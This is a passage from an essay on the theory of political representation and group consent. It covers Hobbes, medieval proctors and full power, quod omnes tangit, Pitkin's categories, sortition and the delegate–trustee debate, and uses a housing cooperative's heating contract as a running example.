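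A better reply draws on Skinner, who stresses that Hobbes's sovereigns do not own their power but hold an office, whose fundamental duty is to procure the safety and contentment of the people. Pitkin would therefore be wrong to say that the sovereign has no duties. But for Hobbes, the sovereign answers to God for these duties, and his subjects can neither accuse him of a breach nor release him from them. If a man promises his neighbour that he will feed her cat, his duty concerns the cat, but he owes it to the neighbour. Similarly, the sovereign has duties concerning his subjects but owes those duties to God. Pitkin can still make the narrower objection that the sovereign owes nothing to his subjects. We normally expect representatives to owe something to the people they represent, and the cooperative's members would expect this of their chair.

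### Whether the sovereign represents the subjects or the state

So far the subjects have been both the people who authorize the sovereign and the people he represents, but Skinner separates these roles. On his reading, the subjects authorize the sovereign to represent a further person, the state, which comes into existence when they unite. He calls the state a "purely artificial person", meaning one that can act only through a representative authorized by somebody else. The authority to represent the state, like an overseer's authority to represent a bridge, comes from those who have dominion over it. Subjects have dominion over the state because they brought it into being, as a mother does her infant. When the sovereign makes a law, the state has truly made it, whereas a speech by Agamemnon on the stage is Agamemnon's only by fiction.

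The political theorist David Runciman argues that the state is a "person by fiction", like Hobbes's bridge. He reasons that an action truly belongs to a represented party only if that party authorized the representative, and that the state cannot authorize anybody. The fiction is useful because it allows the state to remain the same while kings succeed one another and subjects are born and die. Skinner later accepted Runciman's view.

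More recent critics reject both descriptions. Hobbes says that nobody can represent a bridge until there is a civil government, so if the state were the same kind of person as a bridge, it would have to exist before anyone could create it. Skinner and Runciman also need to explain why subjects should own actions that someone performs in the name of a different person. The critics propose that the person of the state is only the set of relations in which the sovereign represents each subject who authorized him.

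Hobbes's wording gives some support to each side. He describes the sovereign as "the absolute Representative of all the subjects", which favours the critics, but he also defines the commonwealth as "one person" and says the sovereign carries this person, which favours Skinner and Runciman. The point about civil government seems to be the strongest evidence on either side. Skinner may be trying to get around it with his comparison to the mother and her infant, since she has dominion before there is any state, but Hobbes never applies that comparison to the authorization of a sovereign.

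If the sovereign represents each subject, he might have less power than Hobbes appears to give him. Some critics argue that he cannot do in a subject's name what no reasonable person could accept as their own act, such as punishing people at random. This would soften the theory considerably, but it is hard to reconcile with Hobbes's claim that David did Uriah no injury by having him killed.

The choice also affects who is bound, and for how long. If the cooperative's chair speaks for the cooperative, her heating contract can remain binding after all 300 present members have left, but her consent does not waive any household's claim to its own energy readings. If she speaks for each member, she can waive those claims for everyone who gave her that power, but she will need new authorization from each person who moves in.

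## Full power and the consent of all in medieval assemblies

Four centuries before *Leviathan*, lawyers were already dealing with the difference between speaking for a body and speaking for each of its members. Towns, monasteries and cathedral chapters (the priests who ran a cathedral alongside its bishop) owned property and had lawsuits. Since such a body could not appear in court itself, it sent a proctor, a person with a written mandate to act for it. Teachers of Roman law, and the canonists who taught the law of the Church, had to work out what a proctor could bind his senders to and which of them had to agree beforehand. Kings later adopted these answers when they summoned assemblies to approve taxes.

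### Proctors and their mandates

In Roman law a mandate was a contract by which one person handled a lawsuit or a piece of business for another. Post (1943) explains in *Plena Potestas and Consent in Medieval Assemblies* that the person who gave the mandate had to accept the contract the agent made or the judgment the agent received, provided the agent honestly kept to the mandate's terms. The canonist Tancred held that a mandate must name whoever appointed the proctor, identify the case, and promise to ratify what the proctor did in it. A seal or a notary's attestation helped show that the document was genuine.

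The phrase "full power", in Latin *plena potestas*, comes from a ruling in Justinian's Code, a sixth-century collection of imperial laws. If a proctor, or legal representative, exceeded a mandate for one matter, the people who sent him lost nothing by it. If he had full power, the judgment bound them, but they could sue him if he had cheated them. A medieval town could therefore give its proctor full power and still take him to court for fraud, whereas Hobbes's subjects could never accuse their sovereign of injuring them.

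Commentators disagreed about which words conferred full power. Many accepted a grant of "free and general administration", or of power to do whatever the sender could do if present. Accursius, who compiled the standard medieval commentary on Roman law, thought that a general mandate alone did not allow a proctor to settle a case. Baldus, a fourteenth-century jurist, added that even the widest formula never covered giving the sender's property away, squandering it or committing a crime. By these rules, a cooperative's chair with a general mandate to handle its legal affairs could sue the heating supplier but could not settle the claim for half the money.

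Courts wanted full power largely for the sake of the opposing party. Philippe de Beaumanoir, who wrote down the customs of the region around Beauvais in the thirteenth century, advised people to answer only a proctor with a sufficient mandate, so that if they won, the person behind the proctor would be answerable for the result. Otherwise, the losing side could disown its proctor and start again. Judges also disliked the delays when a proctor had to go home for instructions. According to the jurist Bartolus, a party who sent a proctor with an insufficient mandate had in effect declared that he did not want to come, and the court need not summon him again.

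However, a gap in the mandate was sometimes a valid excuse. In 1283, proctors for the clergy of the province of Canterbury had come to answer one royal request for money when the king made another. They told their archbishop that their power did not cover the second request, and he gave them time to consult. But when the cathedral chapter of Nîmes empowered its proctor only to appear, discuss and report back in 1303, the French king's officials judged the mandate insufficient. The Canterbury proctors had full power over the business their senders knew about, whereas the Nîmes proctor apparently had no power to decide anything.

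The party who demands full power usually wants something from the people who must grant it. In 1264 a legate, the pope's envoy, ordered French cathedral chapters to send proctors with power to consent to his will, without telling them what it would be. A tract from Reims, perhaps by a writer called Drogo, complained that this enslaved the churches. The complaint seems fair, because a mandate that covers whatever the other side may ask for lets that side decide how far it extends. If the party that wants the cooperative's energy readings also drafts the chair's commission, the members have reason to read the commission closely.

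### The summonses of 1295

In the autumn of 1295 Edward I of England was at war with France and expected an invasion. He called a parliament to Westminster for November, and his letters, translated in Fordham's *Three Summonses to the Parliament of 1295*, set different requirements for different people. Earls and barons only had to come in person. The archbishop of Canterbury also had to bring one proctor for his chapter and two for the clergy of his diocese, with "full and sufficient power" to consider, ordain and provide for the danger along with the king. The sheriff of Northamptonshire had to arrange the election of two knights for the county, two citizens from each city and two burgesses from each borough (a town with its own privileges).

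The knights and townsmen also needed full and sufficient power, for themselves and for their communities. Edward explained at the end of his letter to the sheriff that the business must not remain unfinished "for defect of this power". Like a judge, he did not want representatives to say that they must first ask the people at home.

He used different verbs for different groups, though. The clergy's proctors were to consider and ordain, but the knights and townsmen needed power only for "doing what shall then be ordained according to the common counsel". They therefore set out with authority to implement a decision that nobody had yet made and that others might make. The wording also varied from one summons to another. In 1282 Edward wanted representatives to hear and do what would be explained to them on his behalf, and in 1290 he wanted knights who could advise on, and consent to, whatever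 the magnates agreed.

Historians have disagreed about whether full power amounted to consent. In *The Plena Potestas of English Parliamentary Representatives* (1934), J. G. Edwards traced it partly to the king's wish for assured consent to taxation and partly to the feudal rule that extraordinary payments needed consent. He thought Parliament's later legal sovereignty had two roots, full power and Parliament's role as a high court. His case has some force, since a king who insists that representatives be able to bind their communities seems to admit that he needs them to do so. Other historians took full power to be little more than a promise to submit.

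Post thought both sides had neglected the law of proctors. He argued that a medieval parliament worked much like a court, in which the king put his case and the communities' representatives answered it. They could defend local rights, present petitions and bargain over the amount of a tax. But if the king showed a "case of necessity", such as an invasion, they had no legal right to refuse. Their consent was therefore "judicial" rather than sovereign, like that of a defendant who sends a proctor with full power and so accepts in advance that the judgment will bind him, even if he disagrees with it.

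Henry III's request for money from the English clergy in 1226 supports this view. The canons of Salisbury told their proctors to argue for a tax of a twentieth, but did not tell them to refuse if the tax was necessary, and the assembly granted a sixteenth. But proving necessity was not always a formality, at least when the people listening were powerful. English magnates and prelates once refused Henry a subsidy, arguing that he had too little evidence that the French king was about to break a truce.

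Edward's dealings with merchants in 1303 are harder to classify. In a writ in *Records Concerning Parliament (1297-1306)*, he said he had learned that various English merchants were willing to pay new customs duties in return for privileges that foreign merchants enjoyed. He nevertheless summoned citizens and burgesses to York, with full power for their communities, for a "discussion and conference". He evidently wanted an agreement from people who could also bind the other merchants.

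I think Post's account fits the wording of 1295 better, because the knights had to bring power to do what others ordained, which seems unlike a request for a free decision. Edwards may still be right about the longer term, because when kings keep asking for consent, people may come to think they can withhold it. Post relied heavily on legal theory, while Elizabeth Brown later turned to the records of practice. *L'usage de la plena potestas dans les assemblées médiévales* (Decoster, 2016) reviews the controversy.

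Another objection, from the historian S. B. Chrimes, was that full power was local and so could not explain why an act of Parliament bound places without representatives. Post replied that a community that ignored a proper summons was in default, like a defendant who stays away from court. This may explain why absent communities were bound, but it hardly shows that they consented.

### From guardians to kingdoms

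Edward began his letter to the archbishop by citing a "most just law" that "what affects all, by all should be approved", the maxim known as *quod omnes tangit*. He left the maxim out of the letters to the earl and the sheriff.

The maxim comes from a rule in Justinian's Code about guardians. Guardians who jointly managed a child's property could end the arrangement only if all of them agreed, because it touched them all alike. Condorelli (2013), in *Quod omnes tangit, debet ab omnibus approbari*, traces the phrase into Church law. An anonymous French canonist of the 1180s or early 1190s used it in discussing a heretical pope. He reasoned that heresy touches all the Church's judges, so perhaps all of them should condemn it. Pope Innocent III used it to require a bishop and an archdeacon to act together in appointing or removing a rural dean, since the dean served them both.

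His successor Honorius III ruled on a case closer to politics. The archbishop of Sens and his bishops had refused to admit the proctors of their cathedral chapters to a provincial council, and the chapters appealed. Honorius ordered the bishops to let the proctors take part, especially in business that concerned the chapters, and the standard commentary on his ruling cited the maxim in support. In 1298 Boniface VIII included the maxim among the general rules of law at the end of his law book, the *Liber Sextus*.

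By then rulers had been using it for decades. Emperor Frederick II cited it when he called an assembly in 1244. Vasselot de Régné (2020), in *Quod omnes similiter tangit ab omnibus comprobetur*, finds that assemblies under Philip III of France also relied on it, and that the magnates' consent helped ensure that the magnates carried out the assembly's decisions. In the sixteenth century the Spanish Dominican friar Bartolomé de Las Casas used it to argue that Spain could legitimately rule the peoples of the Indies only with their free consent, which the Spaniards had to seek by persuasion and not by force.

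Guardianship is an odd model for a kingdom, because a child has only a few guardians, who are all known and can meet in one room. When two rival popes divided the Church after 1378, Conrad of Gelnhausen called for a general council to settle the dispute. He could not expect every Christian to attend, so he wrote that what touches all should be dealt with by all "or on behalf of all". The addition makes the maxim usable for large groups, but it also lets representatives give the approval, so following the maxim no longer shows whether any particular person has agreed.

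### What touches each and what touches the body

Bernard of Pavia, who did much to spread the maxim in the late twelfth century, held that a chapter should seek the consent of all its members, but that the majority prevailed unless the minority had a reasonable ground for its dissent. If approval by all had required unanimity, a single canon could have stopped his chapter from doing anything.

Later canonists explained when a majority was enough. Bernard of Parma, who wrote the standard commentary on the popes' rulings, and after him Dino del Mugello distinguished what is common to several people as individuals from what is common to them as a body. If several people own a field and want to grant a neighbour a right of way over it, every owner must agree or the grant is void. But if the matter belongs to a body, the majority's decision counts as the decision of all.

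The canonist Johannes Andreae applied the idea to acolytes, lower-ranking clergy who could marry. He thought the pope could require celibacy of future acolytes, but not of those who were already acolytes. Bartolus gave the general reason that everyone must consent to a decision that would prejudice them individually.

Request (a), for a new heating contract, looks like a matter for the body because it concerns a plant that the cooperative owns. Roman lawyers required a body to summon all its members and have two thirds of them present, and a majority of those present could then decide. In a cooperative of 300, with the minimum of 200 present, 101 votes would be enough, so just over a third of the members could bind the rest once all had been summoned.

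But a contract can mix the two kinds of matter. The Reims tract of 1264 also complained about proctors who had agreed to a tax of a tenth on behalf of their chapters. It argued that the chapters could pay only from their common goods, and that the individual canons owed nothing, because nobody had asked them and a body's debts are not its members' debts. By the same reasoning, 101 votes could commit the cooperative's common fund to the heating contract. But a clause making each household personally liable for the supplier's bills would need each household's agreement, unless the members had accepted this liability when they joined.

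Request (b), for the energy readings of each flat, needs each household's consent if each household has its own claim to its readings. A majority could not waive the claims of those who voted against, even if it voted to give the chair full power. But one refusal would have less effect here than among the owners of the field. A right of way is useless unless it crosses the whole field, so one owner's refusal stops it for everyone. Energy readings can usually be separated, so 299 households could release theirs while the last one kept its own.

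Sometimes they can't be separated. If the cooperative also gives out the building's total consumption, anyone can find the missing household's use by subtracting the other 299 readings. The household's refusal would then have to cover the total as well to achieve anything. The rule about acolytes suggests a partial solution. The cooperative could make sharing readings a condition of membership for people who join later, while leaving present members' claims alone.

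The distinction helps only once we know whose right is at stake. If the cooperative insists that the readings belong to it, we cannot use the canonists' test to determine whether it is correct.

Bernard of Parma divided a body's business into two kinds. A majority was enough for things the body had to do, such as holding elections. For optional matters, such as a chapter's statute on how to divide the income from its members' posts, everyone had to agree, though "as a body" and not as individuals. Perhaps he meant that they had to meet and decide together, so collecting 300 separate signatures would not be enough. Under this distinction, a heating contract is presumably necessary in a building that needs heat, but it is less clear that a thirty-year contract is necessary.

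### Who is touched, and what they may do about it

The word "touches" has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, a decision touches people when it takes away some of their rights. Under a rule in the Digest, Justinian's collection of extracts from Roman jurists, someone who grants a right to draw water needs the consent of the owners of the land where the water rises, and also of those who already have a right to use it, because the grant reduces what they have. Bernard of Parma used a wider sense when he allowed laypeople into Church councils dealing with faith or marriage, since those subjects concern them.

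The narrow sense fits consent better, since people can waive only their own claims. If being affected were enough to require consent, the cooperative would need permission from every neighbour who might hear its new boiler. But the narrow sense can exclude people with much at stake. Post notes that medieval lawyers did not recognise serfs as having rights that needed representation, except through their masters. A subtenant whose daily habits show in a flat's energy readings could be in a similar position if the cooperative asked only the member who holds the lease.

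Officials could also choose the sense that suited them. The French jurist Jean Faure thought that when a matter touches many people, a ruler need only summon the officers of an organised community, or the prelates or lords of people without an organisation. He observed that the French royal court departed from this in lawsuits, where it called the inhabitants and let them appoint a proctor. But when it wanted to collect taxes, it called only the prelates, barons and notable towns.

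The meaning of "approved" is equally uncertain. In a dispute between the archbishops of Bordeaux and Bourges over which was superior, the proctor for Bordeaux asked for a delay so that his archbishop could consult the clergy of the province, whose rights were also at stake. The pope later asked those clergy to consent to his decision, but any chapter that refused had to come to his court and explain why. The clergy had a right to be heard, and perhaps to change his mind, but no veto. That may be all an outvoted member can expect over the heating contract. It would not be enough for the energy readings, because if the chair hands over a householder's readings after she objects at a meeting, she has not consented.

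The rule that decisions belonged to the "greater and sounder part" also protected dissenters within a Church body, since a minority with better reasons could in principle defeat a majority. Hobbes's method of cancelling opposed votes offers no such protection, because it counts foolish and wise votes equally. But the canonists' rule required a superior to decide which part was sounder. No such superior existed for the election of a pope, and in 1179 Alexander III required a two-thirds majority instead. A housing cooperative with no higher authority to review its members' reasons would also have to decide by numbers.

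None of this applies to a right that people hold as individuals. The owner of a small share in the field can refuse a path for a bad reason or no reason, and may demand a high price for agreeing to it. The canonists allowed this, although it can be hard on the other owners. The case against the household that withholds its energy readings is weaker, since its neighbours can still release theirs.

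## Formal, descriptive and symbolic representation in Pitkin

Hobbes and the medieval lawyers mainly wanted to know whether a representative could bind the people he spoke for. But people also say that a flag represents a country, or that a sample of voters represents the electorate, and neither can bind anyone. Hanna Pitkin, who taught political theory at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished these uses in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which is still the usual starting point for work on the subject.

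Pitkin studied how people ordinarily use words. *Hanna Fenichel Pitkin and the Dilemmas of Political Thinking* (Mathiowetz, 2016) reports that she thought theorists who stipulate a tidy meaning tend to hide a problem instead of solving it, and that a departure from everyday usage often marks a weak point in an argument. She used this method to argue that Hobbes had left out half of what "representative" means. She compared the concept to a complicated structure in the middle of a dark enclosure, which theorists have photographed by flash from different angles. Each photograph may be accurate, but a theorist is wrong to take one for the whole structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she never explains how the different views fit together, since she sometimes treats them as parts of one structure and sometimes stresses that they conflict.

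She did think they shared a core idea, that to represent something is to make it present again when it is absent. If all 300 members of the cooperative come to a meeting and vote, nobody represents them. Brito Vieira and Runciman (2008) point out in *Representation* that without some gap between the representative and the represented, we would have only presentation. The Latin verb *repraesentare* originally meant only to present, so a Roman general who showed himself to a crowd "represented" himself. The gap makes group consent difficult, because a member who was not in the room must somehow count as having agreed there.

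### Authorization and accountability

Pitkin's formal view of representation concerns two arrangements surrounding a representative, authorization and accountability. Authorization is how someone gains the standing to act for others, for instance by election or appointment. Accountability is how those others can make the representative answer afterwards, for instance by voting them out. Either can exist without the other. Hobbes's sovereign has authorization but never has to answer to his subjects, while a cooperative's gardener has to answer to the board for the hedges but has no power to sign anything on its behalf. A medieval town had both when it gave its proctor full power and could sue him for fraud.

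Neither half of the formal view specifies what a representative should do between authorization and being held to account. Suppose the cooperative elects two chairs in successive years under the same rules. One spends the winter comparing heating suppliers, and the other signs with the first supplier who calls. Both have authorization and both face an election in May, so the formal view gives no grounds for calling the first a better representative. Accountability requires only that the members be able to vote out either chair, and they could vote out the diligent one because they dislike her voice. Pitkin wrote that the formal theorist "allowed of no limits on, or standards for, the conduct of a representative".

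Defenders of accountability usually hope it will improve conduct, because a chair who expects an election has a reason to find out what the members will want by then. They may well be right, but we need a standard other than accountability to tell whether her conduct has improved.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as the power to punish from an older meaning, in which representatives give an account of what they did and why. She argues that if a group can find someone who already wants what its members want, it does better to put its effort into choosing that person than into watching them. The group and its representative can then question each other occasionally to check that they still agree. This might suit a housing cooperative, where members seldom have time to monitor the chair.

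Authorization matters when someone consents, because consent removes a duty at that moment, whereas accountability comes later. If the chair hands over every flat's energy readings, the members can vote her out in May, but they can't get the readings back. An outside party therefore needs to know what the chair has authority to do. The members need to think about accountability earlier, when they decide how much authority to give her.

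### Symbols and the much-loved founder

A symbol represents something by serving as a focus for people's feelings about it. Sutherland's *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do* quotes an example from the philosopher A. Phillips Griffiths, in which a monarch represents the majesty of the state even though everyone knows that he is "a rather silly little man". A symbol represents something if people accept it as doing so, even though it need not resemble what it represents and people may have chosen it for no particular reason.

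Suppose the members love the woman who founded the cooperative, and her photograph hangs in the lobby, but she holds no office. If she tells the heating supplier "we consent", that does not create a contract. The members can love her without intending her to decide anything. They might all agree to the contract if she asked them to, but their own agreement would then bind them.

If, however, the members had let her sign for repairs for twenty years and had always paid the bills, a supplier could reasonably argue that they had authorized her by their conduct. But the same argument would apply to an unpopular caretaker whom they had allowed to sign.

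Symbolic standing can still help someone acquire authority. Sutherland gives the example of Indira Gandhi, whose surname helped her gain power in India, although it came from her marriage and she was not related to Mahatma Gandhi. The name may have attracted votes, but she needed those votes to govern. Pitkin was wary of acceptance as a test of representation because a leader can produce it by working on people's emotions. Her extreme example was fascism, in which the leader shapes the followers to his own will and then claims to represent them.

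### Likeness and the perfect sample

In descriptive representation, the representative resembles the people represented. John Adams wrote in 1776 that a legislature should be an exact portrait, in miniature, of the people at large. Griffiths explained that he is a descriptive representative of his generation if others can safely infer things about his contemporaries from what they know about him. He added that nobody can make him one, since he either resembles them already or does not. The cooperative can't make a member typical by electing her chair. A lawyer, by contrast, can commit a client to a settlement without resembling the client.

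Sixty of the cooperative's 300 members could form a perfect sample, in which every age, income and opinion is as common as it is among the 300. If forty of the sixty favour the heating contract, we can infer that 200 of the 300 do. But this result, like that of any survey, does not give the supplier a contract, because neither the other 240 members nor the charter authorized the sixty to vote for the rest.

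Likeness also can't determine which group should decide, because many groups of sixty would resemble the cooperative about equally well. If the members were evenly divided, two independent random samples of sixty would produce opposite majorities about two times in five. In those cases, if likeness were enough to bind the cooperative, it would have both accepted and refused the same contract.

Pitkin objected that likeness leaves "no room for representation as accountability". People can answer for what they do but hardly for what they are. A young mother resembles the other young mothers in age and family whether she votes to close the cooperative's playroom or to keep it open. Pitkin concluded that people should choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like.

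Someone also has to decide which likeness to look for. Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, criticises Pitkin's phrase "standing for" because it obscures her own observation that a picture represents its subject *as* something. A panel that matches the cooperative in age and income portrays it as a mixture of ages and incomes. One that matches it in energy use portrays it as a mixture of heavy and light users, and would probably be more helpful in discussing the heating contract. The choice between these portraits may affect what the panel recommends.

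### When likeness is worth having

The political theorist Anne Phillips answered Pitkin with four arguments for descriptive representation:

- Members of disadvantaged groups benefit from seeing people like themselves in office, and some will follow their example.
- Groups that others have betrayed may trust only their own members, whose presence also partly compensates for past injustice.
- People from excluded groups can raise interests that everyone else has overlooked.
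- A more diverse set of representatives encourages participation and strengthens the legitimacy of democratic institutions.

None of these arguments implies that likeness gives anyone the power to bind a group. The argument about overlooked interests bears most directly on consent. A board of three retired people might approve the release of energy readings without thinking of a nurse who works nights, whose readings would show when her flat is empty. A board member who also worked nights would probably have raised the point. The board could have found out by asking the nurse, but it would have needed to know there was something to ask.

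Mansbridge calls likeness a "contingent good", which a group needs only in certain circumstances. She identifies four:

- Mistrust makes it hard for a group to communicate with representatives from outside it.
- The group's interests are new or unclear, so representatives have to work out for themselves what would serve it.
- Others have seriously doubted that members of the group are able to rule.
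- Past discrimination has left people unwilling to accept a government's decisions as legitimate.

This seems more useful than a general verdict for or against likeness. Most members of the cooperative know they want reliable heat at a low price, so a competent chair of any age could negotiate the heating contract. They are less likely to have settled views about who should see their energy readings, so the board has more reason to include people who live in different ways when it decides that question. Wissenburg argues in *Substantive Representation in a Post-Democratic Environment* that only representation as acting for others has an uncontroversial justification. Mansbridge could accept this, since she does not claim that likeness is always valuable.

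Some people make the stronger claim that only members of a group can understand it. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that, on an extreme version of this claim, even a representative from the group could not convey its views to outsiders, because no outsider could grasp them. She also describes cases in which a representative from outside the group may be preferable, such as when members would risk harm by speaking. A resident hiding from a violent former partner has excellent reason both to object to the release of energy readings and to avoid explaining the objection at a meeting.

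The political theorist Iris Marion Young warned that including one voice can suppress others, as when a Latino representative inadvertently represents straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. She thought this difficulty arises whenever one person represents many, so nobody should expect a representative to be identical with the represented. The housing officer who asked one young mother to speak for all the young families made this mistake, since some of those families may have two incomes and others none. Young separates people's interests and opinions from their perspectives, which show in the kinds of questions they raise. The young mother may well share many questions with the other parents, such as whether the boiler will be noisy at nap time, but disagree with them about the contract. Her likeness to them is therefore a better reason to let her ask questions than to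 treat her answers as theirs.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

Citizens' assemblies are harder to classify, because public authorities often set them up and their members are also meant to resemble the public. Organizers draw names at random, and the people chosen hear evidence and make recommendations. British Columbia used an assembly to design a new electoral system. In a 2005 referendum, nearly 58 per cent of voters supported the assembly's proposal, short of the 60 per cent required.

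Brown (2006), in *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation*, argues that members of citizen panels that meet for only a few days do not have authority to act for other people. He says citizens might consent to having their governors chosen by lot, but the draw itself does not express anyone's consent. Every republican constitution from ancient Rome to the Italian Renaissance used lotteries in some way, and Brown attributes the disappearance of lotteries at the end of the eighteenth century partly to the rise of consent as a source of legitimacy. He thinks random selection gives people only a "lay authority" to contribute from their own experience, insight or emotion.

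Brown seems right about the draw, but somebody must first adopt a rule that gives powers to the people drawn. Suppose a cooperative's charter lets sixty members, drawn by lot each spring, decide on heating contracts. If most of them vote for a thirty-year contract, the cooperative has agreed to it, just as if an authorized chair had signed it. The lottery only selects who holds that power, as a rule appointing the oldest member as chair would. If a student drew sixty names from the same list for a dissertation survey, their answers would not commit the cooperative to anything, because no rule gives them that power.

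The panels in Brown's article had no authority to make binding decisions, and the legislatures that sponsored some of them asked only for advice. American courts choose jurors partly at random, and juries do make binding decisions, but only about the facts or, at most, the law. A lottery authorized by a rule can therefore give people standing to bind others, but only within the powers that the rule confers. The charter could not let the panel release the other 240 households' energy readings if each household has a claim to its own readings and has not agreed to such a rule.

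The panel's likeness to the membership gives members a reason to adopt the rule, since sixty people will often decide much as the whole membership would have after hearing the same evidence. It does not increase the panel's authority. If the charter instead let one member, drawn by lot, decide alone, she would have the same power to bind the cooperative, even though one person could not resemble all the rest.

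Brito Vieira and Runciman prefer to distinguish representatives who are told what to do, those who decide what to do, and those who copy the people they represent. A panel chosen by lot can be a copy in this sense, because it decides as a smaller version of the group. This makes likeness look more like a way of acting than Pitkin's "standing for" suggests.

Such a group is seldom an exact copy of the population it is drawn from. People who volunteer to spend their weekends on boilers are not typical, so organizers may pay participants and help with childcare, and Sutherland would ideally make attendance compulsory. After a week of evidence, the sixty will also know more than the 240 who stayed at home. Their vote may then show what the others would think if they had heard the same evidence, but this does not mean that the others have actually agreed.

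Sutherland adds that likeness belongs only to the panel as a whole. A single member who drafts or argues for a clause is not a statistical sample of anybody, so Sutherland would have the panel hear advocates for and against a proposal and then vote in secret. Gastil and Wright (2018), in *Legislature by Lot*, would give a chamber chosen by lot a larger role alongside an elected one, partly to give citizens more control over the political agenda. The cooperative's members could authorize either arrangement. But if one confident panellist writes the proposal, a vote on it by sixty typical people is less reassuring. The panellists also leave their role when they have finished, so the members cannot vote them out and can only ask them to explain their decision.

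### Authority and evidence in a claim of consent

Suppose the heating supplier wants to show that the cooperative has consented to its contract. The minutes of the chair's election establish this if the charter lets her sign contracts of that kind. The date of the next election establishes much less, but if she explains the contract and the members then re-elect her, that is some evidence that they can tolerate it. An advisory vote by sixty members drawn by lot is usually better evidence of what the members think, and their discussion may raise an objection the board missed. A warm letter from the founder may make the members more willing to tolerate workmen in the basement, but it is very little evidence that they accept the terms.

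These pieces of evidence can conflict. If the panel votes fifty to ten against the contract and the chair then signs it, acting within her commission, the contract is still valid. The members may then ask whether she should have signed it knowing that most of them were opposed, and they can't answer that from how she was elected or how closely she resembles them.

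## Acting for others as a delegate or as a trustee

Whether the chair should sign a heating contract that the panel has rejected depends on what representatives are supposed to do for people. Pitkin thought the views based on formal arrangements, likeness and symbols all left this out, so she added a fourth, substantive representation, which concerns how a representative acts on behalf of others. In her definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representing people means promoting their interest in a way that responds to their wishes and treats them as capable of acting and judging for themselves.

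A representative can respond to people's wishes without always carrying them out. Pitkin required only that the wishes be "potentially there and potentially relevant". A chair can replace a valve without asking the members and still represent them, provided that their objections would have made a difference to her. Hobbes allowed an overseer to represent a bridge, but nobody can represent a bridge in Pitkin's sense, because it has no judgment to respond to.

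### Interests and wishes

A wish is what someone wants, and an interest is what would be good for them. Suppose most members want to keep the old boiler because replacing it is expensive, but an engineer has told the chair that it will fail before spring. If she acts as a delegate, she keeps the boiler because the members want to, whereas a trustee would replace it because she judges that to be best for them.

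Pitkin called the dispute between these positions the mandate–independence controversy and wrote that, as far as the meaning of "representation" goes, "both sides are right". The chair would be only a messenger, and not really acting, if she just repeated the members' decisions. But if she went against their wishes year after year, it would be hard to say that they were acting through her. Representation requires both that she act and that they act through her, so Pitkin concluded that there must be no serious, persistent conflict between a representative and the represented. When they do disagree, she thought, the representative owes them a good explanation of why their wishes don't match their interest.

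This is a reasonable test of a chair's whole term in office, but it is little help in judging a single decision. A chair who follows the members' wishes for ten years and then releases everyone's energy readings against their will has not been persistently at odds with them, even though the release cannot be undone.

Pitkin's test also assumes that people can be wrong about their own interests. Some theorists identify interests with the preferences people express, while others appeal to an objective standard. An objective standard fits the boiler case, since hardly anyone wants to be cold in February and the engineer knows more than the members do. It fits privacy less clearly, because the harm of a neighbour learning when someone goes to bed depends largely on how much that person minds, and the chair has no special knowledge of that.

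### The case for binding instructions

People who favour instructions can point out that the represented bear the consequences. The 300 members will pay for the heat, while the chair may have reasons of her own for preferring a supplier, such as wanting to finish the negotiations before her holiday. If the members tell her exactly what to sign, they agree to the terms themselves and don't have to rely on her character. They can also check afterwards whether she did what they asked.

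Towns in colonial New England often instructed their representatives. In 1765 John Adams drafted instructions from Braintree, Massachusetts, telling its representative to oppose the Stamp Act, a British tax on printed paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia associates the delegate's side most strongly with James Madison, who warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". But in August 1789, when the first US Congress was debating the Bill of Rights, Madison spoke against a proposal to add a right of the people to instruct their representatives. He argued that a representative could not be obliged to obey an instruction to violate the constitution, and the House rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 10.

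France abolished binding instructions at about the same time. The Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, met in May 1789, and many deputies brought instructions from their electors. Some nobles had orders to refuse any vote in which the three groups sat together. If all these deputies had gone home for new orders, a few districts could have held up the assembly, much as a proctor without full power could hold up a medieval court. In June Louis XVI declared such restrictions void, and in July the deputies, now calling themselves the National Assembly, refused to let the restrictions block their work. The constitution of 1791 made every deputy a representative of the whole nation and forbade voters to give him a mandate.

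This removed the delay but left a puzzle about consent. A noble whose electors had told him to refuse had no authority from them to agree. If his vote bound them anyway, the authority must have come from somewhere else. The Assembly said it came from the nation, but those electors could reasonably have asked when the nation had given it.

### Burke at Bristol

Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774) is the best-known defence of a representative's independent judgment. Burke had previously sat for Wendover, where the voters were a lord's tenants and voted as the lord wished. When the lord could no longer nominate Burke, two merchants put him forward at Bristol, then Britain's second port, after voting had begun. Burke won, and gave the speech at the end of the poll, just after the other successful candidate had told the voters that his own will ought to be subservient to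 theirs.

Burke accepted much of this. He thought a member should stay in close touch with his constituents, give great weight to their wishes and always prefer their interest to his own. But he also thought a member must use his own judgment on their behalf, and that one who gives it up for their opinion "betrays, instead of serving you". Burke granted that the voters' will should certainly prevail if government were a matter of will, but he thought it was a matter of reason. He asked what sort of reasoning it could be when "the determination precedes the discussion" and the people who decide are three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments.

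Distance matters less now that a chair can telephone the members during a negotiation, but they still won't have heard what she has heard. Conditional instructions help a little. The members could tell her to sign if the engineer confirms that the boiler is failing and the price stays below a certain figure. But they can attach conditions only to things they have thought of, and discussion is useful partly because it raises others.

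Burke also argued that a member should serve the interest of the whole nation. He described Parliament as a deliberative assembly of one nation with one interest, not "a congress of ambassadors from different and hostile interests." Once Bristol has chosen a member, he said, that man is a member of Parliament and should oppose anything Bristol wants that is plainly bad for the rest of the country.

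Burke's argument fits the cooperative's board better than its chair. Board members who meet to decide what is best for the building resemble Burke's Parliament, and a member elected by the top-floor flats should probably not insist on a new roof if the foundations are cracking. But when the chair negotiates with the heating supplier, the two sides want different prices. She then closely resembles one of Burke's ambassadors, and his reasons for rejecting instructions apply to her only in part. The members may still want to leave her some room to bargain, but she has no duty to seek the common good of the cooperative and the supplier.

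Burke's constituents could still punish him for his judgment. He had supported freer trade for Ireland and relief for Catholics, both unpopular in Bristol, and he withdrew from the 1780 election there because he expected to lose.

### Representing people who had no vote

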